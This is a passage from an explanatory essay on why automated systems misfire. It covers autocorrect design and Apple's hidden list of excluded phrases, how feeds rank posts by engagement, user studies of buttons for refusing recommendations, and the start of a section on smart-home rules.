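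Revision also creates a risk that the keyboard will change a word after the user has checked it and moved on. Ouyang and colleagues suggest limiting revision to very recent words and requiring very high confidence.

### Why iPhones wrote "ducking"

For years, iPhones changed a common swear word to "ducking", which differs by one neighbouring key. Kocienda called this a judgement call in an interview reported by The Daily Dot. His team decided the software shouldn't put swear words into a message that "might be going to your grandma."

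The team was stricter about slurs. In Yale Alumni Magazine's *Ever wondered who created autocorrect?*, Kocienda said he had researched the worst things people call each other and added them to the dictionary, marked so that the software wouldn't suggest them. But the complaint he heard most often was that autocorrect got in the way of swearing.

Declining to suggest an obscenity does little harm, because the user can still type it, but replacing one the user has typed needs a stronger justification. Suppose only one in a hundred people who type the swear word meant "ducking". Replacing it is then wrong 99 times out of 100, and worthwhile only if leaving an accidental obscenity does more than 99 times as much harm as changing an intended one. That may be true in a message to a grandmother or an employer, but is unlikely to be in an argument between friends.

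One workaround, recommended by the Daily Dot, was to add swear words to the phone's contacts so that it would treat them as names. Apple changed the feature in 2023. That June, its software chief, Craig Federighi, announced that the keyboard would stop turning the word into "ducking" (Fortune, 2023). MacRumors' *iOS 17 Promises to Dramatically Improve iPhone's Autocorrect* (2023) explains that the new system would learn a user's typing habits and so avoid some corrections. Learning from each user is a sensible compromise, because it lets people who swear do so without making obscenities more likely for everyone else.

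A keyboard can also fail by leaving a typing mistake uncorrected. In 2013, Michael Keller ran misspelled words through an iPhone simulator and found more than 14,000 words that the phone recognised when spelled correctly but did not correct when misspelled. The Dish's *spellchecking blindspots* (2013) quotes his results. Most of the words were technical or rare, such as "nephrotoxin", but the list also included "abortion", "rape" and "murder", so people writing about these serious subjects got less help with typing mistakes.

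Apple still keeps certain words and phrases out of the iPhone keyboard's suggestions. Users can't enter most of them by swiping either, but can type them letter by letter as normal. In November 2026, Reuters reported that a researcher, Derik Kauffman, had extracted the undisclosed list from the iPhone's keyboard data. *Phrases excluded from iPhone keyboard suggestions and swipe typing* (2026) counts 4,513 English entries in iOS 27.0, and Meduza's *Apple blocked swipe-typing for 100,000 words and phrases* (2026) gives Kauffman's estimate of about 100,000 across nearly 30 languages.

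The restriction does more harm when people swipe, because the keyboard has no typed letters to keep and must enter some word. *iPhone keyboard quietly refuses to suggest about 100,000 phrases, researcher finds* (2026) describes Reuters' test of a small sample. Swiping "United Ireland" often produced "United Iceland", and "white man" became "white mean", although "red man" was entered correctly. Most phrases on the list are vulgar or concern drugs, sex or violence, but some are political, including "Tibetan independence". Apple told Reuters that the keyboard avoids suggestions that might be inappropriate or offensive, but didn't explain the political phrases. In mid-November, Apple's support page described no setting to turn the list off.

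Kauffman first noticed the problem when swipe typing repeatedly had trouble with "white man" but not "black man". Most people who got "United Iceland" would presumably have assumed they had swiped inaccurately.

### How much a wrong correction costs

Kocienda has said that one bad correction wipes out the goodwill from 19 good ones (BGR, *Former Apple Designer Explains Why Autocorrect On The iPhone Is Better*). Taken literally, this makes a wrong correction 19 times as bad as a right one is good, so a keyboard should change a word only when it is more than 95% confident in the correction. That is a penalty of about 2.9 on the scale used for "far" and "fat". But Kocienda was describing how people feel about autocorrect and hadn't measured the ratio.

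Alharbi, Stuerzlinger and Putze (2020), in *The Effects of Predictive Features of Mobile Keyboards on Text Entry Speed*, measured the time lost. They recruited 170 people online to copy 30 short phrases each, and analysed results from the 150 who followed the instructions. Participants used their own Android phones with the built-in corrections switched off. A web page supplied simulated corrections, so the researchers knew what each person was trying to type and what the software had changed. The simulation was simpler than Gboard's decoder. It replaced apparent misspellings with dictionary words fewer than three edits away, counting each letter added, removed or changed as one edit.

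The software made 1,238 corrections, affecting about 3% of words, and 93% of them were right. The most common typos were versions of "you" and "the", such as "ypu" and "tge". Fixing a wrong correction took 5.5 seconds on average. People immediately undid 30% of the wrong corrections with the backspace key and left 36% in place, either because they did not notice or did not care. There were fewer than 90 wrong corrections, so these percentages are rough.

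In phrases where the study's participants fixed their own mistakes, they spent an average of 2.72 seconds on the fixes. If a good correction saves that much time and a bad one wastes 5.5 seconds, autocorrection saves time overall when more than 5.5/(5.5 + 2.72), or about 67%, of its corrections are right. The simulated system's 93% was well above that threshold but below the one implied by Kocienda's ratio.

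The gap between 67% and 95% depends on harm that typing times don't measure. Participants were copying phrases for a study, so an uncorrected mistake embarrassed nobody, but in a real message it might confuse or offend someone. A designer who considers only typing speed will therefore make a keyboard that corrects too readily.

Alharbi and colleagues also found that autocorrection had no significant effect on typing speed. The statistics they report for this result are inconsistent, because a t-value of 5.15 can't go with a p-value of 0.61. A t-value of 0.515 would, so the decimal point may be misplaced.

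More importantly, the study compared phrases with and without corrections by the software, not typing with autocorrection on and off. The phrases with corrections mostly contained typing mistakes, which people would otherwise have had to fix themselves or leave. If people finished those phrases about as quickly as the others, autocorrection may have been saving them time after all.

Suggested words did worse, although tapping one of the three words above the keyboard saved participants an average of 3.43 characters per phrase. Each word they chose this way took about two seconds longer than a word they typed in full. Length may explain part of the difference, since the chosen words averaged seven letters, compared with about four for words in the full set of phrases. Participants also paused for almost a second before choosing, probably to read the options.

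Apple similarly found in its own tests that most users typed much faster when they finished words themselves instead of using suggestions, according to Lifehacker's *Stop Misusing Autocorrect* (2018). Kocienda blamed the time and attention people lose when they switch between typing and reading. A suggestion is a way of asking users which word they mean, and even a brief question can take longer to answer than the word takes to type. Suggestions are still useful for words the user can't spell.

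### Names and second languages

Most of the wrong corrections in Alharbi and colleagues' study involved names of people, companies or places, including Dowd, Diane, Lara and Omaha. "Dowd", for example, is one letter away from "down". The choice of dictionary probably made the problem worse, because the phrases came from emails written by employees of Enron, an American energy company, while the dictionary contained the 40,000 most frequent words in Project Gutenberg, a collection of mostly old books.

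A modern dictionary would include Diane and Omaha but still lack many surnames. Suppose a decoder like Gboard's rates a common word as 10,000 times more likely than an unfamiliar name. That gives the common word an advantage of 9.2 on the logarithmic scale. If the two differ by one neighbouring key, hitting the right key in the middle gives the name an advantage of only 1.65. The valid-word penalty doesn't protect the name either, because the name isn't in the dictionary, so the keyboard would change it even if the user typed it carefully.

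Someone called Dowd may type their name more often than most other words. The prior is reasonable for the population as a whole but badly wrong for them, so they keep seeing the same mistake, as some families did with the camera that kept displaying blink warnings. In Britain, a campaign called "I am not a typo" began in 2024 to press technology companies to recognise more people's names.

Adding every name to everyone's dictionary would leave a great many typos uncorrected. Teh, for example, is a fairly common surname in Malaysia and Singapore, but "teh" is also one of the most common misspellings of "the". A keyboard that never accepts "teh" will keep changing the surname to "the".

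It makes more sense to give each user a different vocabulary. Ouyang and colleagues describe adding words from a user's contacts and from phrases the user has typed before. They note that people rarely need more than 100,000 words in a language, but the vocabulary has to include the right ones. Drawing words from contacts is probably also why adding a swear word to the iPhone's contacts worked. A personal vocabulary helps less the first time someone types the name of a person who isn't in their contacts.

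People who mix languages have a related problem. iDrop News' *Inventor of the iPhone's Autocorrect Feature Explains How It Works* gives the example of a keyboard in Canada that changed ".ca", the ending of Canadian web addresses, to ".ça", which contains the French word for "that". Ouyang and colleagues' account of French typing suggests why. Users get é and è by holding down the E key, so all three letters have the same spatial score, and the choice between them depends on the language model. If the iPhone treats c and ç the same way, even a perfectly placed tap on the C key doesn't favor ".ca" over ".ça".

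Keyboards have even more trouble when someone changes language in the middle of a sentence. If a Spanish speaker types "pero" (but) in an English message, the word is one letter away from "zero", and an English language model gives "pero" a low probability. The keyboard could consider both languages at once, but then it would have more valid words to confuse, and an English typo might also be a Spanish word.

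Mendes (2026), in *iOS and iPadOS 27 expand language support for several system features*, reports more than 30 new languages and variants across Apple features that include the keyboard. This should help people whose language had little support. Someone who switches between two supported languages also needs the keyboard to identify the language of each word.

### Easier undo and better guesses

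The simplest remedy is to make mistakes easier to see and reverse. Since iOS 17, the iPhone has briefly underlined words it has corrected, and tapping one restores what the user typed, according to Apple's *iOS 17 is available today* (2023). This should reduce the harm of wrong corrections, especially if many of the mistakes people leave in place went unnoticed.

Undo works best when the user typed the right word. Alharbi and colleagues found that the typed text was closer than the replacement to the intended word in only 52% of wrong corrections. One participant aiming for "should" typed "sholid", and the software changed it to "solid". Undoing that change would have restored the typo, so a list of alternatives would be more useful in such cases.

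iOS 17 also introduced a transformer, the kind of neural network behind modern AI chatbots, to predict words on the phone. The writer of *iOS 17 Dramatically Improves Autocorrect With Smarter Algorithms And Smarter UI* found that it left the slang word "wut" alone, whereas a phone running iOS 16 kept changing it to "wit". He called his own test "very unscientific", but it is the kind of improvement that a better model of informal language ought to bring.

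Keyboards can also learn mistakes from their users. At least in the past, the iPhone's personal dictionary would add an unfamiliar word after someone had typed it three times, so anyone who made the same typo three times could teach it the typo. Requiring more repetitions would make this less likely, but a person with an unusual name would have to correct the keyboard more times before it learned the name.

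A keyboard can also learn where each person's fingers land. Sivek and Riley found that users rarely hit the physical centres of the keys, and that they missed in different ways. One tended to land to the left of the T, another below it and slightly to the right. Gboard therefore began estimating a personal centre for each of seven groups of keys, using the most recent 800 or so touches. It learned only from tapped words that matched the final text. To protect privacy, Gboard kept the touches on the phone and stored them without their exact order, so that nobody could reconstruct the messages.

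The researchers also narrowed the assumed scatter of touches. For English outside the United States, the best value of σ with personal centres was 0.40 instead of 0.55. By the formula above, someone aiming for a key is then about 23 times as likely to touch its centre as someone aiming for the neighbouring key, up from five times, unless the fixed maximum limits the difference. The keyboard therefore gives more weight to what the user typed and less to what people usually write.

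The improvements were small. In British English, the share of words that users changed after entering them fell by 1.88% in relative terms, and typing speed rose by 0.51%. Zhang and colleagues later put that share at between 4.5% and 7% in the places they studied, so a 1.88% reduction means roughly one fewer change per thousand words. Narrowing σ without personal centres had already reduced the share by 1.40%. Still, personalisation beat the best version without it in every language and region tested except English in India.

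Sivek and Riley did not adjust for how people held their phones. A person typing with one thumb on a bus may miss in a different direction than when using both thumbs at a desk, and a single set of personal centres averages the two. Other researchers had reduced errors in smaller experiments by accounting for posture, but Gboard had no reliable way to detect it.

Zhang and colleagues improved the other half of the formula by replacing Gboard's language model, which considered only short runs of words, with a small neural network that could use more of the preceding text. In live tests, the share of words users changed fell by between 0.26% in American English and 1.19% in British English. The American version was stronger to begin with, so it had less room to improve.

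Zhang and colleagues had to keep their network small so that the keyboard would stay fast. It had only 6.4 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model, and covered 30,000 of the keyboard's 170,000 words. The keyboard scored the rest without using the context, so a rare name already in the dictionary could gain less from the new model than an ordinary word. Even with this small network, decoding took 17–28% longer on average, though the researchers say that users did not notice.

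Gboard's developers tried replacing the whole decoder with a neural network but did not adopt it. The existing system contained a decade of engineers' knowledge about typing errors that was hard to reproduce in one model. It was also easier to repair, because engineers could fix a particular bad correction directly by changing the relevant weight, which they could not do in a neural decoder.

Larger models are more practical when the user asks for help with a finished sentence, because they don't have to respond to every tap. Google has added a Proofread command to Gboard on some phones that corrects a passage on request. In iOS 27, Write with Siri can edit existing text almost anywhere the user types, according to iClarified's *iOS 27 Release Notes* (2026). It requires an iPhone 15 Pro or later. Correcting a whole sentence gives the software more context, and the user is ready to check the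 result. But the software can change more words at once, so the user has more to check.

iOS 27 adds automatic proofreading as well. MacRumors' *Apple Intelligence Gains Smarter Writing Tools in iOS 27* says that it shows spelling and grammar suggestions as people type, so the user decides whether to accept them. Ordinary autocorrect still makes its own changes. An earlier report, MacRumors' *iOS 27 Rumored to Feature Keyboard Upgrade* (2026), said that Apple was considering a keyboard that would suggest alternative words too, but the release notes don't mention one.

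Kocienda had asked in his WIRED essay whether people wanted software to intervene more in what they wrote. MacRumors readers had mixed reactions when Apple announced the new tools. One reader hoped, in the highest-rated comment, that "all of this can be turned off", while another thought automatic proofreading could be useful but wanted to be able to switch off individual features.

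## Why do feeds recommend things people say they do not want?

The people who build feeds judge them by what users click, watch and share, although users later regret a lot of that clicking and watching. They rely on this behavior because they have no direct way to check a recommendation. A keyboard's developers can compare its guess with the word the user finally sends, but people often open a feed with nothing particular in mind, and nothing they do afterwards shows which video they would have liked best.

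### How a feed puts posts in order

A platform holds too many posts to score them all for every user, so the software first gathers a smaller set of candidates. On X, formerly Twitter, these come from the accounts a user follows and from a search of everyone else's posts, according to xAI, which publishes the code. A platform can find candidates from strangers by looking at what similar people watch. YouTube gives the example of a tennis fan who has never watched a jazz video. If other people who like the same tennis videos also enjoy jazz, YouTube may recommend jazz videos to the fan.

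A model then predicts how the user would respond to each candidate. Depending on the platform, it may estimate the chance of a click, a like, a share or a reply, and how long the user would watch. The software multiplies each prediction by a weight, adds up the results and sorts the candidates by their totals:

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …

Each p is a prediction, and each w is how much that response counts.

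Suppose a feed can recommend a bread recipe or a political quarrel, and users can respond only by liking or replying. A like counts as 1. The probabilities here are invented.

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score if a reply counts 1 | Score if a reply counts 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bread recipe | 10% | 0.5% | 0.105 | 0.15 |
| Political quarrel | 4% | 3% | 0.07 | 0.34 |

The recipe ranks first when a reply counts the same as a like, and the quarrel ranks first when a reply counts ten times as much. The order changes when a reply counts 2.4 times as much as a like. Both rankings use the same predictions, which may be perfectly accurate, so a better model would not settle which post belongs on top. Someone has to decide how much a reply should count, just as someone has to decide how much harm a wrong correction does before setting a sensible threshold for a keyboard's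 autocorrect.

Weights can also be negative. *X just open-sourced its algorithm again. This time it's one model* describes a leaked file from 2023 in which a user's report counted about −369 and a reply that the post's author engaged with counted +75, so one expected report cancelled about five such replies. If the quarrel in the table had even a 0.1% chance of a report, a weight of −369 would lower its score by 0.37 and put the recipe back on top.

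Once the posts are on the screen, the platform records what the user does and trains its models on the results. This evidence is skewed towards the posts the user sees. If the quarrel appears first and the user replies "this is disgraceful", the platform gains another example of a reply, but it gets no evidence of whether the user would have liked the recipe if they never scroll down to it.

### From clicks to watch time

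Until 2012, YouTube's search results and suggestions favoured videos that attracted clicks, which rewarded misleading titles and thumbnails. In its later account of the system, YouTube describes someone looking for highlights of a Wimbledon match who keeps clicking on videos that turn out to show a fan talking in a bedroom. The system counted each of those clicks as a success, even though the viewer had not found the highlights.

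Suppose 20% of people click on the fan's video but leave after half a minute on average, while 5% click on the real highlights and stay for eight minutes. A feed that ranks by clicks will put the fan's video first, because it gets four times as many. If the feed instead ranks by expected watch time, which is the chance of a click multiplied by the average minutes watched, the highlights come first, with 0.4 minutes against 0.1.

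YouTube says that views fell by 20% as soon as it began using watch time. According to Business Insider, the engineer responsible worried until the figures showed that just as many people were visiting the site and watch time was rising. On this evidence, watch time was a better proxy than clicks, since many of the lost views were presumably of videos that people abandoned.

But YouTube drew a stronger conclusion in a 2012 post, telling video makers that if viewers were watching more, "it signals to us that they're happier". It said it favoured videos that contributed to a longer viewing session, including whatever the viewer watched next, rather than simply favouring long videos. It also mentioned that more watching meant more revenue for video makers.

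Fortune (2019) reported that critics inside and outside YouTube thought its focus on watch time had rewarded outlandish and offensive videos, and that the company was working on a metric of "quality watch time". YouTube now also uses satisfaction surveys, and in its account of the system it concedes that "not all watchtime is equal". The writer of that account, who helped build the system, admits to having stayed up late watching random videos.

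Facebook had a similar problem with reactions, the small faces that users can choose instead of a plain like. Internal documents that reached the press in 2021 showed that from 2017 the company counted each reaction, including the angry face, as five likes. It later cut the angry face's weight in stages, to zero in 2020. Someone who taps an angry face may be angry about the news in the post, at whoever posted it, or that it is in their feed at all. By giving the angry face a single positive weight, Facebook treated all three as requests for more.

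### The host and the bowl of chips

A click is poor evidence of what someone wants, because people click before they know what they will get. Watch time can also mislead, even though viewers can leave at any moment. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, explain why this can happen even to a platform that cares only about its users' welfare.

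They compare the platform to a party host. A guest finishes a bowl of potato chips, so the host refills it, and the guest finishes that too. The host may be right that the guest loves chips, but the guest may have been hoping that someone would take the bowl away, even while eating from it. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would have been a fairly safe choice.

In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, an impulsive self and a reflective self share control of each user. The impulsive self reacts only to the item on the screen. If the item appeals to it, the user moves on to the next one without considering whether to leave. Otherwise, the reflective self decides whether to stay. The reflective self also decides whether to open the app, taking into account the chance of getting stuck there. They count the reflective self's preferences as what the user really wants.

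The model has four quantities:

- p is the probability that an item appeals to the impulsive self. The paper calls this "moreishness".
- q is the probability, after each item, that the reflective self is still interested. The paper calls this "span".
- v̄ is the average value of an item to the reflective self while it is still interested.
- W is the value of whatever else the user could have done in the time that one item takes.

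If the reflective self loses interest with probability 1 − q after each item, it wants 1/(1 − q) items on average, just as it takes six rolls of a die on average to get a six. The user may then keep going on impulse. The chance of at least one extra item is p, the chance of at least two is p², and so on, so the user consumes p + p² + p³ + … = p/(1 − p) extra items on average.

Each item that the reflective self wants brings a net gain of v̄ − W, and each extra item loses W. The expected length of a session and the user's expected welfare are therefore

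length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

welfare = (v̄ − W)/(1 − q) − Wp/(1 − p)

If the welfare would be negative, the user does not open the app.

If W = 1, v̄ = 1.5 and q = 0.9, the user wants ten items on average and gains 0.5 from each.

| Moreishness (p) | Items wanted | Extra items | Session length | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 1 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 10 | 4 | 14 | 1 |
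| 0.9 | 10 | 9 | 19 | −4 |

As the content becomes more moreish, sessions grow from 10 items to 14 while the user's welfare falls from 5 to 1. When moreishness reaches 0.9, a session would leave the user worse off than doing something else, so they stay away. This would baffle the platform, which sees engagement rise steadily until the user abruptly quits.

The longest sessions the user will tolerate come at p = 5/6, where they last 15 items and the user's welfare is zero. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever a platform can change only the moreishness of its content, maximizing session length leaves the user no better off than if they had never opened the app.

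A session can also grow to 14 items because the content has improved. If p is zero and the user now wants 14 items, welfare rises from 5 to 7. A platform that sees sessions grow from 10 items to 14 can't tell from their length whether welfare has risen to 7 or fallen to 1.

Moreish content isn't always bad for the user, since a funny video may appeal to both selves. Suppose each item's value rises with its moreishness, so that v̄ = 1.5 + 0.4p, and the other numbers stay the same. Welfare is highest, at 6, when p is 0.5 and sessions last 11 items. A platform aiming for the longest sessions would push p to about 0.9, where they last between 18 and 19 items and welfare is zero. Some moreishness helps the user here, but a platform that looks only at session length can't tell when adding more starts to reduce welfare.

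The same reasoning applies to features such as autoplay, which can have very different effects depending on what plays next. For some content, popularity is a good guide. On a poster about the model, Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that the most-viewed calculus tutorial might well be the best one.

One objection to giving the reflective self the final say is that someone who spends an evening on silly videos and says the next day that they should have read a book may be reporting what they think they ought to want. The model also assumes that people correctly estimate what an average visit is worth to them. But people may keep opening an app that leaves them worse off, which would make its popularity even weaker evidence that they value it.

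People describe the kind of conflict in the model. Participants in research by Mozilla, the foundation behind the Firefox browser, gave reasons for watching videos they didn't want YouTube to recommend again. Some videos were "guilty pleasures", some had drawn them in with clickbait, and they had opened others by accident.

### What people said about the posts they got

In February 2023, researchers from outside Twitter surveyed 806 of its American users to find out whether what people engage with on a real platform differs from what they prefer. They used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets the ranking algorithm would have shown each person, and the first ten the person would have seen in a simple list of the latest tweets from accounts they followed. Participants saw both sets in random order and answered questions about each tweet, including whether they wanted to see others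 like it. Some took part in several of the study's four waves, for a total of 1,730 sessions.

The design was strong because the researchers registered their main analyses in advance and had each person judge both sets, so differences between people could not explain the results. They reported effects in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely the answers varied.

Overall, participants rated the algorithm's choices 0.06 standard deviations higher than the latest tweets. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a random tweet chosen by the algorithm would be rated higher than a random one from the latest tweets only about 52% of the time. For political tweets, participants rated the algorithm's choices 0.18 standard deviations lower than the latest tweets.

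The algorithm's political tweets were also more hostile. Participants judged that 62% of them expressed anger and 46% expressed animosity towards the other political side, compared with 52% and 38% in the simple list. After reading the algorithm's choices, people felt worse about their political opponents, by 0.17 standard deviations. These results fit a system that gives people what they react to, as in the earlier example of the quarrel, although the study did not test which weights were responsible.

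The researchers then tried ranking by stated preference. Of the roughly 20 tweets each person had rated, they kept the ten that the person most wanted to see more of. The new selection was less angry and less partisan, but almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the other side. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, but hostility towards their opponents did not. Ranking by what people say they want could therefore reinforce echo chambers, in which people mostly meet views they already hold. A platform could, however, look for polite posts from the other side, which the researchers could not do with only about 20 tweets per person.

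X has since replaced that system. The version it released in January 2026 ranks posts with a model based on Grok, the company's chatbot, and drops the old system's hand-made rules, according to PPC Land. It still combines predicted engagements into a score, so it may well have the same weakness, though the effects may differ in size. *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, from the German media research institute Leibniz-HBI, points out that any biases now lie in what the model learned during training, where readers of the published code can't see them.

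In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) looked at the same question with Americans aged 18 to 24. Participants had one minute to scroll through eight real Facebook posts and respond as they normally would. They then saw eight similar posts and divided ten coins among them according to how much of each kind they wanted in an ideal feed. They gave significantly more coins to posts from reliable sources, but had engaged no more with those sources than with unreliable ones.

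The researchers counted someone as having a gap if they engaged with low-quality news but gave that category one coin or none. Of the 38 people who passed the other checks, 34 met this criterion, but the test made a gap easy to find. A single careless like was enough, and the researchers told people to respond instinctively under a visible timer. People who showed no gap were not interviewed, so the final 20 participants can't show how common the gap is.

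In the interviews, participants arranged up to 15 posts for an invented person, such as a young conservative or a liberal activist. The feeds they made were less similar to a ranking by total engagement than randomly ordered feeds were. Participants put credible sources near the top and said they wanted balance and accuracy. One placed Fox News next to CNN so that the reader would not get only one kind of content.

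These feeds contained about as much political variety as the engagement ranking, which seems to contradict the worry about echo chambers. But Kim and colleagues had asked people to design a good feed for somebody else, from posts the researchers had chosen to cover both sides, while the Twitter users were saying what they wanted to see themselves. It is easier to recommend a balanced feed to someone else than to read one yourself, so the Twitter result is probably a better guide to what would happen if a platform followed each user's stated wishes.

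Four of the 20 participants produced something close to an engagement ranking. Two did so deliberately, because they were playing a company trying to keep people on its site. The other two wanted an educational and trustworthy feed but didn't know which sources were reliable. Even when someone sincerely says what they value, it may be hard to choose posts that match.

### Do the buttons for refusing a video work?

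Most feeds let users reject a recommendation, which ought to be much clearer evidence of what they don't want than a skipped video. Mozilla's *Does this button work?* describes a 2022 test of YouTube's controls with 22,722 volunteers, who installed a browser extension that added a "Stop Recommending" button to videos. Mozilla randomly assigned the volunteers to groups. Depending on the group, the button sent YouTube a "Dislike", a "Not interested" or a "Don't recommend channel", removed the video from the person's viewing history, or, in the control group, sent nothing.

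Research assistants then compared rejected videos with later recommendations and judged whether they were too similar. They labelled about 40,000 pairs, and Mozilla trained a model on the labels to assess the rest. Compared with sending no feedback, "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43% of unwanted recommendations, removing a video from history 29%, "Dislike" 12% and "Not interested" 11%.

One of Mozilla's volunteers rejected a video about what weekly lunches of cookie dough did to a grandma's bones, and removed it from their history. Within a week, YouTube recommended videos about a dad who ate silica gel and a student who ate 108 gummy antacids. Similar videos kept appearing for three months.

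Unwanted recommendations were uncommon to begin with. Mozilla's *Meager and inadequate* estimates that about 2.3% of all pairs in the control group were too similar. The four percentages come from pairs Mozilla had selected as likely to be similar, so they can be used to compare the controls but not to estimate how often an ordinary user would see an unwanted recommendation.

YouTube objected to Mozilla's method. The Hill's *Dislike button has little impact on YouTube recommendations* quotes a spokeswoman, Elena Hernandez, as saying that Mozilla had not taken account of how the company's systems work. She said the controls do not filter out whole topics or viewpoints because doing so could create echo chambers. On this account, someone who rejects the video about the grandma and the cookie dough has rejected only that video or its channel, not similar videos such as the one about the dad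 and the silica gel.

That is a reasonable defence of the software but not of the button, because a person who presses "Not interested" on the grandma has probably had enough of the whole genre, and nothing on the button indicates that YouTube will interpret it more narrowly. If the control works as YouTube describes, the later recommendations are misfires in the plainest sense. The defence also doesn't cover every case. In the control group, about 0.4% of later recommendations came from the same channel as the rejected video. "Don't recommend channel" cut this to about 0.1%, not zero, though some of those volunteers may have gone back to the channel on their own.

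A later audit, *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (Liu, Wu and Resnick, 2023), used simulated users instead of volunteers and reached a much more favourable conclusion. Each account watched 40 videos on one political or anti-religious topic, then tried 40 times to remove the topic using a single method. Pressing "Not interested" removed 88% of such recommendations from the homepage on average. For accounts that had watched videos by outspoken atheists, the topic's share of the homepage fell from 42% to 2%.

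The two studies put the effect of the same button at 11% and 88%. Part of the difference comes from what they measured. Mozilla compared individual videos wherever YouTube recommended them, while Liu and colleagues measured a topic's share of the top ten homepage recommendations. None of the methods significantly changed the recommendations beside a playing video, which apparently depend mostly on that video. Users' behaviour probably matters more. A simulated user presses the button repeatedly and never watches the topic in the meantime. Mozilla's volunteers went on using YouTube as they liked, and some presumably rejected one video and then watched another just like it.

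Liu and colleagues' results also bear on YouTube's defence. After an account used "Don't recommend channel", nearly all the remaining videos on the topic came from other channels, as the company's description would suggest. But "Not interested" greatly reduced recommendations even from channels that the account had never rejected. The system can evidently generalize from refusals when it gets enough of them.

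Many people never send feedback. In a survey that accompanied the audit, 44% of American adults who use YouTube did not know that the "Not interested" button existed. After excluding the few people who submitted the most feedback, Mozilla found that its own one-click button more than doubled submissions, from 23 to 50 per 1,000 videos watched. People who had the button watched no fewer videos than those who did not.

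TikTok relies even more on behaviour, because it can choose videos for new users before they follow anyone. For *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) ran simulated accounts on TikTok's mobile app. Each account searched for cooking, fitness or sports betting, watched 25 of the results, then scrolled through 200 videos in its feed, watching only those on its topic. Betting made up 44.5% of the feed for these accounts, compared with 1.5% for an account that skipped every video.

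The researchers then copied the accounts' viewing histories onto new ones, so that they could vary the behavior of otherwise identical users. In a test with cooking, the topic made up 30.5% of the videos shown to accounts that kept watching it, 16% for accounts that skipped it, and 4.75% for accounts that marked it "Not Interested". The last figure is close to what an account with no history would get. The accounts that used the button had watched each video first, so the explicit refusal outweighed the watching. But to find the button, users have to hold a finger on the video or open the "Share" menu, which is an odd place for a way to reject something.

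Finally, some accounts went back to watching their old topic. Kaplan and colleagues call it a relapse if such an account then got significantly more of the topic than an account that kept refusing it. This happened in 11 of 15 trials with accounts that had only skipped videos, and in 5 of 15 with accounts that had used the button.

Whether a relapse is a misfire depends on the person. Someone who tires of cooking videos and later watches a few has probably regained interest, and a feed that ignored this would be annoying. Someone trying to give up gambling may do the same with betting videos in a weak moment, and the feed then treats the lapse as a change of mind. Betting accounts relapsed in three of their ten trials, less often than the others, but there were too few trials to tell whether TikTok treats the topic differently.

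The findings of all these audits will become outdated. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) found that earlier TikTok results were hard to reproduce and did not stay valid for long. Audits with simulated users also show what a control can do when it is used with perfect consistency, and few people will use it that way.

### Do platforms misread people, or serve other goals?

These failures could mean that platforms misunderstand their users, or that they understand them well enough and profit from holding their attention. Participants in Kim and colleagues' study leaned towards the profit explanation. One who noticed how much the engagement ranking favoured controversy said, "I wonder if there's money behind that."

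In the model with two selves, even a platform that wants only to make people happy will fill its feed with things they binge on but don't value, if it takes long sessions as a sign of happiness. YouTube made this assumption in 2012 when it said that more watching meant happier viewers, and nothing suggests that the company was insincere. It replaced clicks with watch time to try to measure value better, and accepted a large fall in views as a result.

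But the same model shows why outsiders find it hard to tell the explanations apart. A platform that sells advertising and a platform that tries to serve its users but can measure only session length would both choose the content that keeps people longest. Watch time suited both YouTube's business and its theory of what viewers wanted, so the company had little reason to look for flaws in the theory.

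Both YouTube and TikTok responded strongly when simulated users consistently pressed "Not interested", so both companies can recognize a refusal. Yet nearly half of YouTube's American users had never heard of the button, and TikTok's is behind a menu for sharing. Misreading can't explain why a company makes its best evidence of what people don't want so hard to provide. There may be innocent reasons, such as keeping a small screen uncluttered, but Mozilla's experiment suggests that a more prominent button would bring in far more feedback without reducing viewing. In Engadget's *YouTube's 'dislike' barely works, according to new study on recommendations*, Becca Ricks, who co-wrote Mozilla's report, said that platforms could be asking people what they want "versus just watching what they're doing."

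Misreading therefore seems a good explanation for why feeds recommend the wrong things, but business incentives seem to better explain why the remedies are so hard to find. Better evidence about users will help only if a company is willing to act on it.

The best test of whether a company cares more about satisfaction or viewing time would be a change that made people more satisfied but shortened their sessions. YouTube has published a case that comes close. When it began demoting salacious and tabloid-style videos, it might have expected to lose some viewing, but watch time rose by 0.5% over two and a half months, so it didn't have to choose.

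## Why do smart home routines do the wrong thing?

The owner of a smart home can tell it what they want, whereas a feed has to infer what people want from what they watch. Owners usually do this by writing trigger-action rules, which tend to go wrong because the owner left something out. Some devices instead learn from their owners' habits, and may mistake a one-time action for a habit. Many take spoken commands or gestures, and their microphones or motion sensors may register a command that nobody gave.

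A smart home can follow a rule exactly and still do something its owner never wanted, even though rules should be the most reliable form of automation because they require no guesswork.

### When "if it rains" has two meanings

Palekar, Fernandes and Roesner, in *Analysis of the Susceptibility of Smart Home Programming Interfaces*, use a door to explain the difference between an event and a state. "The door opens" is an event, which happens at one moment, while "the door is open" is a state, which can last all afternoon. People rarely need to distinguish the two in conversation, but the software has to treat a trigger as one or the other.

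In *AutoTap*, Zhang, He and colleagues give the example of someone who wants the window closed when it is raining and writes the rule "IF it begins to rain THEN close the window". The rule responds to an event, the beginning of rain, but the person wants a state in which the window stays closed for as long as the rain lasts.

| Time | What happens | Rule triggered by the event | Rule that maintains the state |
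|---|---|---|---|
| 2:00 | Rain begins with the window open | Window closes | Window closes |
| 2:20 | Someone burns the toast and opens the window | Window stays open | Window closes again |
| 3:00 | Rain stops | Window stays open | Window stays closed |
| 4:00 | Rain begins again | Window closes | Window is already closed |

The two versions behave identically until 2:20. After that, the event version lets in rain for 40 minutes, because it triggers only when rain begins and the rain is already falling. The state version keeps the floor dry but shuts the window while someone is trying to clear smoke from the kitchen. If the owner had first written the event version at 2:30, with the window open and the rain coming in, it would have done nothing until 4:00.

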